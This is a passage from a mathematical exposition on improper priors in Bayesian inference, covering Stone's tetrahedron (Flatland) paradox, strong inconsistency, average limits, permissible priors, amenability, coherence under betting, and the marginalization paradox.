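Joshi presented the example as a counterexample to the likelihood principle, which holds that data should affect conclusions only through the likelihood. When x = 10, the likelihoods of 5, 20 and 21 are equal, but always guessing θ = [x/2] is right at least two times in three, whatever θ is. Joshi argued that the counterexample also works with finitely many values of θ. *A Likelihood Paradox* (1991) disputes both claims. With the ceiling of 1,000, at least, the three-way tie disappears for more than half of the predicted data, because only one value of θ could have produced an x above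 500.

### The tetrahedron

In 1976, Mervyn Stone published a more extreme case, which statisticians call the Flatland paradox. In *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, Wallstrom describes strong inconsistency as one of two arguments from the 1970s that appear to have persuaded most statisticians to abandon improper priors.

Somebody tosses a four-sided die many times and records the results. The faces are marked a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, where a and a⁻¹ are inverses of each other, as are b and b⁻¹. Whenever a result is the inverse of the last symbol in the record, the two annihilate each other and disappear. Call the record at some point θ. If θ is a b a⁻¹ b, for example, tossing a, b or a⁻¹ next makes the record longer, and tossing b⁻¹ shortens it to a b a⁻¹. After one more toss, a statistician sees the new record x, but not θ, and has to judge whether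 that toss caused an annihilation.

Given any non-empty θ, annihilation has probability 1/4, because exactly one of the four faces causes it. If θ is empty, the probability is 0.

Given a non-empty x, there are four possible values of θ, the earlier record. If the last toss added the final symbol of x, θ is x without that symbol. If the last toss annihilated a symbol, θ is x followed by any of the three symbols that don't cancel its end. All four records have a likelihood of 1/4, so under a flat prior they are equally probable, and the posterior probability of annihilation is 3/4. For an empty x, it is 1. Given θ, however, the probability of annihilation is at most 1/4, which is 1/2 less than the smallest posterior probability.

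An analyst who selects priors by symmetry would choose the flat prior here. The records form the free group on two generators, in which one multiplies two records by joining them and cancelling inverses. The flat prior is the only prior, up to a constant factor, that this multiplication leaves unchanged.

Working out what happens when record length has a finite ceiling n requires counting the records. A record of length k can begin with any of four symbols, and each later symbol can be any of the three that don't cancel the one before, so there are 4 · 3ᵏ⁻¹ records of length k. Druilhet (2017) notes in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* that there are 2 · 3ⁿ − 1 records of length at most n, including the empty one.

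| Greatest length n | Records of length at most n | Of length exactly n | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 17 | 12 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 485 | 324 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 118,097 | 78,732 | 0.667 |

Two thirds of the records have the greatest possible length, however large n is, whereas the last of the integers from 1 to n makes up only 1/n of the set. The free group is not amenable, and amenability rules out such inconsistencies.

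Suppose θ is uniform on the records of length at most n. If x has length n or n + 1, an annihilation would require a θ longer than n, so the truncated posterior probability of an annihilation is 0. For large n, Druilhet's calculation gives the following.

| Length of x | Probability of such an x | Posterior probability of annihilation |
|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| n | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 to n − 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
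| 0 | almost 0 | 1 |

The average is 1/4, as it should be, but only if the prior describes how θ really arises. Druilhet imagines a statistician who believes that θ has at most some hundreds of thousands of symbols and sets n to several million to be safe. Every record the statistician expects to see is then far shorter than n symbols, and for all of them the posterior probability of annihilation is 3/4. The prior is proper, and the probabilities still average correctly over the data it predicts, but nearly all of those data are records far longer than any the statistician expects, because the number of possible records triples with each added symbol. So a proper prior with n set too high can be as misleading in practice as the flat one.

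### Jaynes counts the tosses

Jaynes replied to the version of the tetrahedron example that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave in a 1986 paper. The first of his two objections is that the two probabilities rest on different assumptions. In his view, 1/4 is based on the assumption that all sequences of tosses are equally likely, and 3/4 on the assumption that all records are.

This does not explain the conflict. The last toss is fair and independent of the earlier ones, so annihilation has probability 1/4 given any non-empty θ, whatever the prior on θ. Both figures therefore hold under the flat prior on records. Under the truncated prior, which makes all records up to length n equally likely, annihilation also has probability 1/4 given θ.

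His second objection is stronger. The story says that repeated tosses of a die produced the record, and tosses do not make all records equally likely. A particular record of length 20 could come from tens of trillions of different sequences of 40 tosses, but a particular record of length 40 could come from only one. Jaynes therefore brings in the number of tosses n, including the last, and works out the answer from the length y of the final record:

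- Each toss adds one symbol or removes one. If there were m annihilations, then y = n − 2m, so m = (n − y)/2.
- The first toss cannot annihilate anything, which leaves n − 1 tosses at which the annihilations could have happened.
- If they are equally likely to have happened at any of these, the probability that the last toss was one of them is m/(n − 1), or (n − y)/(2(n − 1)).

The probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 don't appear in the formula because n and y determine the number of annihilations. For a record of average length, about n/2, the formula gives about 1/4 again. The next table shows the formula's values for a record with 40 symbols.

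| Number of tosses n | Annihilations | Probability that the last toss was one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 160 | 60 | 0.38 |

The formula is an approximation because a toss can't cause an annihilation when the record is empty, so the tosses are not quite alike. Jaynes also gives an exact solution and finds the difference negligible beyond 20 tosses. That is true for records of ordinary length but not for very short ones. If the final record is empty, the last toss must have caused an annihilation, but the formula gives this a probability of about ½. An empty record is extremely unlikely after many tosses, though.

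For someone who knows n, this is the right way to answer the question, and it can't produce an inconsistency. But it doesn't answer Stone's question, because it uses a uniform distribution on sequences of tosses, while Stone was testing the flat prior on records that the symmetry argument leads to. Druilhet shows that the tosses are not essential to the example. Suppose that each symbol of θ after the first is drawn at random from the three that don't cancel the symbol before, and that only the last toss uses all four faces. Then nothing is annihilated before the last toss, and the length of θ is the number of draws. The model for x given θ is unchanged, so the flat prior still leads to 3/4.

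### Flat over records or over lengths

Jaynes's formula requires the number of tosses, n, which the statistician in the story does not know. The statistician Bruce Hill pointed this out in 1980. If n is unknown, it needs its own prior, and the answer depends on that prior. Druilhet also credits Hill as the first to see the importance of the distribution of the record's length.

Suppose the statistician puts a flat, improper prior on n, the number of tosses before the last one. The weight this gives to each length of θ is the sum, over all n, of the probability that the record has that length after n tosses. The record grows by half a symbol per toss on average, and the sum is exactly 2 for every length from 1 upwards and 1.5 for length 0. The resulting prior on length is therefore flat except at 0. The posterior probability of annihilation is then 1/4 for every non-empty x, which agrees with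 the probability given θ.

Druilhet arrives at almost the same prior directly, by giving each length the same weight and dividing it equally among the records of that length. A single record of length k then has a weight proportional to 1/3ᵏ. He concludes that the flat prior's fault is how strongly it favours greater lengths, not its infinite total. There are nine times as many records of length k + 1 as of length k − 1, so the flat prior favours the greater length by nine to one. If x has length k, the model favours the shorter θ by three to one. Multiplying the two gives odds of three to one for the longer θ, and so for annihilation.

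Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that the same arithmetic explains the example by Fraser, Monette and Ng. In binary, replacing θ by [θ/2] removes the last digit, and the other two outcomes add a 0 or a 1. Apart from the special case θ = 1, the observation has one digit fewer than θ with probability 1/3 and one digit more with probability 2/3. For an observation with k digits, there are four times as many integers with k + 1 digits as with k − 1. The model's odds of two to one that θ is shorter than the observation therefore become odds of two to one that it is longer. The weights 1/θ remove the conflict because they give each number of digits nearly the same total weight.

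So a prior that looks neutral on one scale can be extreme on another, and the model determines which scale matters, which means an analyst cannot tell from the prior alone whether it will cause this problem. In the example of the factory's serial numbers, the flat prior does not cause it, because the likelihood does not depend on how many binary digits N has.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld instead treat failures of conglomerability as a real feature of finitely additive probability, not as mistakes. A finitely additive limit of the truncated priors can give annihilation a probability of 1/4 overall and 3/4 given each non-empty x. In their 1984 paper, they conclude that countable additivity is more than a harmless convenience if giving it up changes results about conditioning.

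The tetrahedron probabilities meet de Finetti's own standard of coherence, which considers only finitely many bets at a time. Heath and Sudderth (1976) use a stricter standard in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, allowing a gambler to have a bet ready for every possible observation. They prove that someone's probabilities are coherent in this sense exactly when they follow from some finitely additive prior, and that those from an improper prior need not be. An analyst who gives annihilation a probability of 3/4 after every record would lose to a gambler who bets against it each time. Whether this counts as irrational depends on whether a plan for infinitely many possible records is a fair test. It seems fair for a statistician who intends to use the same method on whatever data turn up.

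Fraser (1976), commenting on Stone's paper, saw the examples as a problem mainly for committed Bayesians, since few other statisticians expect a single theory of inference to answer every question. Stone's own standard for a flat prior was more practical. *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, which refers to his papers from 1961 onwards, describes an unbounded prior as at best a convenient approximation that should be justifiable as a limit of what proper priors give. In the tetrahedron example, the flat prior's posterior is such a limit for any fixed record. But for two thirds of the records that a truncated prior predicts, the truncated prior's posterior rules out annihilation, while the flat prior's posterior gives it a probability of 3/4. Raising the ceiling does not reduce that share, and Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that strong inconsistency always leaves an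 average error of this kind, whichever proper priors one uses.

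## Whether the improper posterior approximates proper ones on average

If the larger of two serial numbers is 60, the flat prior gives nearly the same posterior as a uniform prior truncated at a million. But an analyst who thought N was equally likely to be any number up to a million would expect serial numbers in the hundreds of thousands. If the larger one were 600,000, the flat prior would give a probability of 0.6 that N exceeds a million, which the truncated prior rules out. The average error over the data that the truncated prior predicts is about one third, and raising the cutoff does not reduce it.

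### Two ways to measure the error

Let Π₁, Π₂, … be proper priors, and let mₙ(x) be the probability of observing x when θ comes from Πₙ:

mₙ(x) = Σ P(x | θ) · Πₙ(θ), summed over θ

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A posterior F is a pointwise limit of the posteriors from these priors if

d(Πₙ(· | x), F(· | x)) → 0 for every fixed x,

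and an average limit if

Σ mₙ(x) · d(Πₙ(· | x), F(· | x)) → 0, summed over x.

With continuous data, integrals replace the sums. A pointwise limit is a good approximation for the observed data when n is large enough. Before seeing any data, someone with the prior Πₙ could expect an average limit to be a good approximation. Mervyn Stone introduced the average limit in the 1960s under the name "probability limit".

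When the improper prior is truncated to a set K, the distance between the resulting posterior and the formal posterior is the formal posterior's probability outside K. If θ is drawn from the truncated prior, x from the model given θ, and θ′ from the formal posterior given x, then the average distance is the probability that θ′ lies outside K.

In the factory example, let M be the ceiling on N and m the larger of the two serial numbers. The formal posterior assigns probability (m − 1)/M to values above M. For a given N, the average of m is 2(N + 1)/3, so the average error is (2N − 1)/(3M). If N is equally likely to be any number from 2 to M, the error averages (M + 1)/(3M), which approaches 1/3 as M grows.

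Observing more serial numbers reduces the average error, but raising the ceiling does not. With k items, the average error approaches 1/(2k − 1) as the ceiling rises, which is 0.2 for three items and about 0.05 for ten. Jeffreys's weights of 1/N give a smaller average error. With two items, it is about 4 per cent for a ceiling of a thousand and 2 per cent for a million, and it slowly approaches 0 as the ceiling rises.

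### Stone's exponential prior

The two kinds of limit can both exist and still differ. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) works through an example of Stone's in which x is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the prior density of θ is exp(aθ) for a fixed nonzero a. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood and normalising gives a normal distribution with mean x + a and variance 1.

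Normal priors with mean an and variance n approach the exponential prior, since their densities are proportional to exp(aθ − θ²/2n) and the second term vanishes for any fixed θ. The posterior from such a prior is normal with variance n/(n + 1) and mean

x + (an − x)/(n + 1).

If x stays fixed while n grows, the fraction approaches a, so the pointwise limit is centred at x + a. But the data this prior predicts are normal with mean an and variance n + 1. They usually lie within a few standard deviations of that mean, where the fraction is close to 0. The average limit is therefore a normal distribution centred at x. The table gives the distance from x to the posterior mean when a = 1.

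| n | Predicted data (mean ± standard deviation) | Shift when x = 3 | Shift when x is one standard deviation above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 ± 10 | 0.960 | −0.100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 ± 100 | 0.9996 | −0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 ± 1,000 | 0.999996 | −0.001 |

The average limit is the posterior from the flat prior, although the rescaled limit of these priors is exponential. The data fall near the point an, where a normal prior with a large variance is almost flat over a distance of a few units. The normal prior resembles the exponential prior only near 0, where almost no data fall. If the analyst used the formal posterior from the exponential prior, the average error would approach 0.383 for a = 1.

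Wallstrom's conclusion that pointwise limits are an unsound basis for inference goes a little too far. If someone's prior really was normal with mean 100 and variance 100, and they then observed x = 3, their posterior should be centred at 3.96, and the formal posterior's value of 4 would be an excellent approximation. But that observation would be almost ten standard deviations from its expected value. The pointwise limit is accurate for data that the prior made nearly impossible, so its accuracy gives little reassurance to someone choosing a prior before the data arrive.

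Whatever the prior, x + a also has a mean squared error of 1 + a² for every θ, while that of x is 1. It is therefore inadmissible under squared error, meaning that another estimator is never worse and sometimes better. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié warn against attributing this to the prior's infinite total. They obtain the same estimator from a proper normal prior with mean a and variance 1 by multiplying the squared error by exp(θ²/2). The usual argument that a proper prior's best estimator is admissible requires a finite expected loss, and here it is infinite.

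### Permissible priors

Berger and colleagues built an averaging requirement into their theory of objective priors. They start from the thought that real parameters are always bounded but that the bounds are hard to specify. An unbounded prior is then useful if it gives nearly the same answers as a prior with any very large bounds. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and require, for some sequence of growing compact sets, that

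Σ mₙ(x) · KL(Πₙ(· | x) ‖ F(· | x)) → 0,

where F is the formal posterior and Πₙ is the prior truncated to the n-th set. A continuous, strictly positive prior is permissible if it meets this condition and its formal posterior is proper for every x. They concede that averaging over data nobody has observed may look odd to some Bayesians. Their answer is that they want a prior that works well when people use it repeatedly with the same model.

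Under the flat prior, the formal posterior approximates the proper ones on average for most location models, in which x = θ + t and the distribution of the error t does not depend on θ. A draw from the formal posterior is θ′ = x − t′, where t′ is a fresh error with the same distribution as t, so θ′ = θ + t − t′. If θ is uniform on [−n, n], then θ′ can fall outside the interval only if θ lies within |t − t′| of an end, and the chance of this goes to 0 as n grows. For a normal error with variance 1, the average total variation error is about 0.56/n, or roughly half a per cent when n is 100.

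This argument works for any error distribution, but the Kullback–Leibler condition is stricter. The divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, by a standard inequality, so if the average divergence goes to 0, the average distance does too, but the average distance can go to 0 when the average divergence does not. Berger and colleagues prove that the flat prior is permissible if the density of t falls faster than 1/|t|^(1 + ε) for some positive ε. They also give an example where the flat prior is not permissible because the tail is heavier, with density 1/(t(log t)²) for t above e. In that example, an observation x far beyond the interval is rare but contributes a divergence of about log x, and the tail is heavy enough to make the average infinite.

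The flat prior has no other fault in that example. It is the invariant prior, and its 95 per cent posterior regions contain θ 95 per cent of the time in repeated sampling. Berger and colleagues think the failure suggests that an analyst using this model may have to consider the true bounds, and they suspect that a second observation would make the flat prior permissible. One could equally conclude that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is too sensitive to rare data.

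### A lower limit on the average error

Berger and colleagues introduced their condition partly because of the Fraser, Monette and Ng example, in which the flat prior is strongly inconsistent. In October 2026, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved that no strongly inconsistent prior can be permissible. Suppose an event A, which may depend on both x and θ, has formal posterior probability at least β for every x, but probability at most α given any θ, where β > α. Then the average total variation error is at least β − α for every proper prior.

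The proof compares averages. Let Q be any proper prior, and let m(x) be the probability of x under Q.

- Given any θ, the event A has probability at most α, so its overall probability under Q is at most α.
- This overall probability is also the average, weighted by m(x), of the posterior probabilities Q(A | x). That average is therefore at most α.
- The formal posterior probability F(A | x) is at least β for every x, so its average with the same weights is at least β.
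- The average of F(A | x) − Q(A | x) is therefore at least β − α. For each x this difference is no larger than the total variation distance between the two posteriors, so the average distance is at least β − α too.

The average error is at least the largest value of β − α over all events A, which is called the set-based extent of strong inconsistency. The proof does not require Q to resemble the improper prior, so a better choice of approximating priors cannot bring the error below this bound.

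In the Fraser, Monette and Ng example, β is 2/3 and α is 1/3, so the average error must be at least 1/3. When the ceiling on θ is high, the truncated and formal posteriors are 2/3 apart for about half the predicted observations and agree for nearly all the others. The average error therefore approaches ½ · 2/3 = 1/3, which is the lower bound.

The divergence is log 3 for the same half of the data, so its average approaches ½ log 3, or about 0.55. Berger and colleagues give the limit as log 3, but the general formula in Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié also gives ½ log 3. Berger and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because the average does not go to 0.

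The flat prior is also strongly inconsistent in the factory, where the likelihood has nothing to do with binary digits. Suppose the larger of two serial numbers is m, and let A be the event that N is at least 2m. Given N, A occurs only if both items come from the lower half of the numbers, which has a probability below 1/4. Under the flat prior, the posterior probability of A is (m − 1)/(2m − 1), which rises from 1/3 at m = 2 toward 1/2 as m grows. With weights of 1/N, it approaches 1/4 instead, in agreement with the model.

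| Example | Probability of the event given θ | Formal posterior probability | Lower limit from this event | Average error for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser, Monette and Ng | 1/3 | at least 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tetrahedron | at most 1/4 | at least 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exponential prior with a = 1 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Factory, two serial numbers | below 1/4 | at least 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

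In the third row, the event is that θ exceeds x + ½, and the approximating priors are the normal distributions. The other rows use uniform priors on growing sets.

### What permissibility leaves open

A prior is permissible if at least one sequence of growing sets works. Berger and colleagues suspected that every other sequence would then work too, but could not prove it. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié published a counterexample in 2021 with a partly deterministic model, and their 2026 paper gives one with an ordinary normal observation. In the 2026 example, the prior density of θ is 1 + exp(θ), which is almost flat for very negative values and almost exponential for large positive ones.

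If the intervals are [−n, n], the exponential part dominates. For n = 10 it contains 99.9 per cent of the total weight, most of it within a few units of the upper end. The truncation then affects most of the predicted data, and the average total variation error approaches 0.52 as n grows. If the intervals are [−exp(2n), n], the flat part dominates because the interval extends so far to the left. The exponential part has about 0.005 per cent of the weight for n = 10. The average error goes to 0 as n grows.

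So this prior is permissible, but only because nearly all the data predicted under the second sequence fall where the prior is flat. That does not reassure an analyst who expects θ to be positive. Permissibility means that the approximation is good on average for some proper priors, but it does not establish whether anyone would hold one of them.

The same prior has a milder form of inconsistency. The event that θ exceeds x has probability ½ given any θ. Its posterior probability is always higher, though it falls from 0.84 when x is 5 to 0.71 when x is 0 and 0.50003 when x is −10. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call a prior weakly inconsistent if the posterior probability of some event exceeds its probability given the parameter for every x and θ, even if the gap can become arbitrarily small. A proper prior cannot be weakly inconsistent either, but a permissible prior can, provided that the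 predicted data move to where the gap disappears.

In the tetrahedron example, the flat prior gives records of length k a total weight that triples with each added symbol, and any constant growth factor above 1 makes the prior strongly inconsistent. If the total weight of length k is instead 2^√k, divided equally among the records of that length, it still grows without bound, but by a factor that approaches 1. The posterior probability of an annihilation is then 0.40 for a record of length 1, 0.29 for length 10 and 0.263 for length 100. This probability is always above 1/4, but the prior is permissible because most of the predicted records are very long, and for those the probability is close to 1/4.

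Conversely, a prior can fail to be permissible without any inconsistency. In an example by Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, θ is a non-negative integer with prior weight 2^θ, and x is θ − 1 or θ + 1 with equal probability, except that x is always θ + 1 when θ is 0 or 2. Then x = 1 can come only from θ = 0, and θ = 0 always gives x = 1. For this pair, every event has the same probability given x as given θ. Strong and weak inconsistency both require a gap between these probabilities for all pairs, so neither can occur here.

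For every x from 4 upwards, though, the posterior probability that θ is x + 1 is 4/5, while the probability of a downward step under the model is only ½. Proper priors that approach this one put almost all their predictive probability on such data, so the average divergence cannot fall below log(5/4), or about 0.22, in the limit. The conflict is as real as in the tetrahedron example, but a single harmless pair of values keeps it from meeting the definition of inconsistency, so the average error is the better diagnostic here.

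### Growing sets with a negligible boundary

For models with a symmetry, whether the invariant prior gives an average limit depends on whether the symmetry group is amenable. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as adding a fixed integer or appending symbols to a tetrahedron record. It is amenable if it has a sequence of growing finite sets (compact sets, in the continuous case) that eventually include every element, and if, for any fixed move, the share of the n-th set that the move carries outside the set goes to 0.

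The table compares the integers from 1 to n with the records of length at most n.

| n | Share of {1, …, n} that leaves when 1 is added | Share of records that leave when the symbol a is appended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

Only the last integer leaves its set, but half of the records leave theirs, because two thirds of them have the greatest possible length and appending *a* makes three quarters of those longer.

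No other choice of finite sets would help the records. If some sequence of sets had a negligible boundary, a finitely additive limit of the uniform distributions on them would give an event the same probability before and after appending any symbol. Such a probability P cannot exist:

- Take all records that end in a and append a⁻¹ to each. This removes the final a, and the results are exactly the records that do not end in a⁻¹.
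- If appending a symbol leaves probabilities unchanged, then P(ends in a) = 1 − P(ends in a⁻¹), so these two events have a total probability of 1.
- In the same way, the records that end in b or b⁻¹ have a total probability of 1.
- No record ends in two different symbols, so these four exclusive events would have a total probability of 2.

Bondar and Milnes (1981), in *Amenability*, survey many conditions of this kind and show that most of them are equivalent, including the existence of a finitely additive probability that the group's moves leave unchanged. Every group in which the order of the moves does not matter is amenable. The group of tetrahedron records is not amenable, nor is the group of all invertible matrices of a given size, from two by two upwards.

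*Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Convergence in Probability to Invariant Posterior Distributions* (Stone, 1970) proves that an invariant posterior is the limit, on average, of posteriors from proper priors exactly when it comes from the right Haar prior and the group is amenable. The right Haar prior is the measure that stays the same when every element of the group is multiplied on the right by a fixed element. A group is amenable if and only if it has a sequence of proper priors that are more and more nearly invariant. The right Haar prior is flat for the real numbers under addition and has density 1/θ for the positive numbers under multiplication.

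Each of Stone's two famous examples violates one of these conditions. The exponential prior is not the Haar prior for the real line under addition, although that group is amenable. In the tetrahedron example, the flat prior on records is the Haar prior, but the group is not amenable. The factory resembles the first case, because doubling N roughly doubles the expected serial numbers. Multiplication is therefore the natural symmetry, and the weights 1/N fit it better than equal weights do.

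According to Bondar and Milnes, the usual defence of an invariant improper prior, that it approximates a proper prior with a large upper bound on the parameter, holds for amenable groups but not in general for others. Much of everyday statistics involves amenable groups, including problems with an unknown mean, an unknown scale, or both.

### Bets against a formal posterior

The same division appears when one tests posteriors by betting against them. In Heath and Sudderth's game, a master of ceremonies picks θ, draws x from the model and announces x. A bookmaker then posts odds on sets of values of θ. A gambler places finitely many bets at those odds, with stakes that may depend on x, and the two settle up once the master of ceremonies reveals θ. The bookmaker is incoherent if the gambler has a plan whose expected winnings exceed some fixed positive amount for every θ, even if the gambler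 can still lose a particular round.

Eaton and Freedman prove that such a plan exists exactly when the bookmaker's posterior is strongly inconsistent. If the inconsistency concerns an event, the gambler only has to sell tickets on that event to the bookmaker, as in the Fraser, Monette and Ng example.

Conversely, suppose a gambler has a plan that wins at least ε on average for every θ. The bookmaker set the odds using the posterior, so the plan's expected winnings under that posterior are 0 for every x. The expected winnings given θ therefore always exceed those given x by at least ε, which is strong inconsistency for sums of money instead of events. The averaging proof also works for bounded sums of money, so the gambler can have no such plan against a posterior that is an average limit.

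De Finetti's original bets had to guarantee a profit and could not depend on data. Eaton and Freedman observe that some people regard allowing bets to depend on data as a minor step, while others regard it as subversive. They also question how relevant such games are to applied work, since few statisticians place bets when they analyse data.

A formal posterior that fails the test can lead to worse estimates as well as lost bets. In an example by Heath and Sudderth, x is uniform between θ/2 and 3θ/2 for an unknown positive θ, and the prior is flat. The probability that θ is at most x is ½ given θ, but only 0.369 under the posterior. A gambler who pays 36.9 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if θ is at most x gains about 13 cents on average, whatever θ is.

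If the loss is the size of the error as a fraction of the estimate, the flat prior leads to the estimate 4x/3 for θ, with an average loss of 0.284. The estimate 2x/√3, about 1.15x, has an average loss of 0.268 for every θ. With a prior density of 1/θ, the event's posterior probability is ½ and the conflict disappears.

The prior that Eaton and Freedman criticize is harder to replace. Jeffreys recommended it for the covariance matrix of several normal measurements, which describes how much each varies and how they vary together. Suppose we have two measurements, both with mean 0, on each of three items, and let S be the sum of the squares of the first measurement over these items. The probability that the first measurement on a fourth item is larger in absolute value than √S is 0.18 for every covariance matrix, but 0.29 under the prediction from Jeffreys's prior, whatever the data.

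Jeffreys's prior is invariant under the group of all invertible matrices, which is not amenable. The triangular matrices form an amenable group, but restricting the symmetry to them makes the analysis depend on the order in which the analyst lists the measurements. Eaton and George (2021), in *Charles Stein and Invariance*, find none of the alternative proposals particularly appealing and do not expect a solution soon.

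For amenable groups, Heath and Sudderth prove coherence differently. They replace the improper prior with a finitely additive probability that is invariant under the group, and show that in translation models it has a proper, countably additive posterior. For a normal mean with known variance, this posterior is the same as the one from the flat prior. Their method also covers a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and the difference between two means when the variances are unequal. So some formal posteriors do follow from a prior whose total is 1, if one accepts a prior that is only finitely additive.

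This reinterpretation has limits. Heath and Sudderth (1989), in *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors*, give conditions under which a formal posterior is coherent, but also an example of a finitely additive prior that has no posterior. Berti and Rigo (1994), in *Coherent Inferences and Improper Priors*, study the finitely additive priors that give probability 0 to every set with finite weight under the improper prior. Under such a prior, a single observation often has probability 0, and then coherence does not restrict what the analyst concludes from it.

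Suppose, for example, that θ is any integer and x is θ − 1, θ or θ + 1 with equal probability. Under the flat prior, once x is observed, θ is equally likely to be x − 1, x or x + 1. An analyst could follow this rule for every observation except x = 60, and after seeing 60 declare that θ is certainly 1,000. The gambler can profit from this only if θ is 59, 60 or 61, so no plan wins a fixed amount for every θ, and the analyst remains coherent. The analyst's posterior is also still a limit on average, because the predicted probability of x = 60 goes to 0, but it is not a pointwise limit. A formal posterior therefore needs to be a limit in both senses to be a good approximation both for the data in hand and for the data a proper prior predicts.

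Haldane's prior for an unknown chance p is a more familiar case. Lane and Sudderth (1983), in *Coherent and Continuous Inference*, prove that if the possible observations or the possible parameters form a compact set, then under continuity conditions every coherent posterior comes from a proper, countably additive prior. The theorem applies to ten trials, because there are only eleven possible numbers of successes. Suppose the analyst uses Haldane's formal posterior for mixed results, and concludes that p is 0 after ten failures and 1 after ten successes. These posteriors are coherent because they are all consistent with the proper prior that gives probability ½ to p = 0 and ½ to p = 1. But that prior gives probability 0 to any mixed result, such as three successes in ten trials, so coherence does not support the posterior that Haldane's prior gives after such a result.

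## The marginalization paradox

Two Bayesians who use the same improper prior can reach different posteriors for the same quantity if one works from all the data and the other first discards a part that seems irrelevant. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published such a case in 1972, and *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference* (Dawid, Stone and Zidek, 1973) added many more. Marginalization means removing a variable from a distribution by summing or integrating over its values.

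### A machine that starts to fail more often

One of the 1973 examples concerns a change point. Suppose a machine in the factory has run for 4 days, then 6 days, then 1 day between breakdowns. The intervals have exponential distributions, so a breakdown rate of η per day means an average interval of 1/η days. The first ζ intervals have an unknown rate η, and any later ones have rate 4η. The analyst wants to know ζ, which can be 1, 2 or 3, where 3 means the rate has not changed, and gives each value a prior probability of 1/3.

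For n intervals x₁, …, xₙ and a rate that changes from η to cη, the likelihood is

cⁿ⁻ᶻ · ηⁿ · exp(−ηS), with z = ζ and S = (x₁ + … + x_ζ) + c(x_ζ₊₁ + … + xₙ).

The two Bayesians in the 1973 paper are called B₁ and B₂. B₁ uses all the data and gives η a flat prior. Integrating the likelihood over η replaces ηⁿ · exp(−ηS) with n!/Sⁿ⁺¹, so B₁'s posterior for ζ is proportional to 1/(c^ζ · Sⁿ⁺¹). Measuring the intervals in hours instead of days would multiply S by 24 for every ζ, and this factor cancels. B₁'s posterior therefore depends only on the ratios between the intervals, here 4 : 6 : 1.

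For this reason, B₂ starts from the ratios alone. Changing η rescales all the intervals by the same factor, so the distribution of the ratios depends on ζ but not on η. B₂ therefore needs no prior on η and obtains a posterior proportional to 1/(c^ζ · Sⁿ).

| ζ | S | B₁, flat prior on η | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.081 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.555 | 0.540 |
| 3 (no change) | 11 | 0.364 | 0.279 |

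The exponents of S are 4 and 3, so B₁'s posterior contains an extra factor of 1/S. This factor depends on the data as well as on ζ, so B₂ cannot reproduce B₁'s answers by choosing a different prior for ζ.

The extra factor comes from the weight the flat prior puts on high rates. The rate estimated from the data is about 3/11 per day if ζ = 3, but only 3/32 if ζ = 1. A flat prior gives rates between 0.2 and 0.4 twice the weight of rates between 0.1 and 0.2, which favors ζ = 3, whereas the density 1/η gives the two ranges equal weight. In general, a prior density of 1/ηᵏ gives B₁ the exponent n + 1 − k, so B₁ and B₂ agree when k = 1.

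### The step that needs a finite total

Let y be the length of the first interval and z now stand for the ratios. B₁'s posterior for ζ is the same for every y, which suggests that it must also be the posterior given z alone. Under a proper prior, this is correct:

- The probability of ζ given z is the average of its probabilities given y and z, weighted by how probable each y is given z.
- If those probabilities are the same for every y, their average is the same number.

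This works only if the weights add up to 1. Under the flat prior on η, the combined weight of y and z is 1/y² times a function of z. Its total over all y is infinite, because 1/y² rises too steeply near 0. Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, describes B₁'s step as cancelling an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction.

The prior 1/η does not make the step valid, because the weight of y is then proportional to 1/y, which also has an infinite total. Lindqvist and Taraldsen therefore regard the agreement under this kind of prior as more of a coincidence than an explanation. They also object to B₂'s calculation if B₂ is meant to share B₁'s prior, because removing η then means cancelling its infinite total weight. Stone, Dawid and Zidek answer in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* that B₂ never had that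 prior and starts from the ratios alone.

The conflict has the same form as the one for two random integers. Given the ratios 4 : 6 : 1, the probability that ζ = 3 is 0.279 for every value of η but 0.364 for every value of y. Both cannot hold under a proper prior.

### Jaynes blames different prior information

In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, Jaynes replies that B₁ and B₂ are solving different problems, because B₁ has prior information about η that B₂ ignores. Such information can matter. If the analyst knew that the machine normally ran for 24 days between breakdowns, intervals of 4, 6 and 1 days would suggest that the rate had risen early on, but they would not if the machine normally ran for 4 days.

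Jaynes also criticizes the proof by Dawid and colleagues that the conflict cannot arise under a proper prior. The proof assumes that B₁'s posterior depends only on the ratios. Jaynes shows that, in the change-point example, this assumption holds only if the prior on η is a power of η, and all such priors are improper. Under a proper prior, the interval lengths matter, so B₂ has no reason to discard them. Donald Fraser had raised this objection in the discussion of the 1973 paper.

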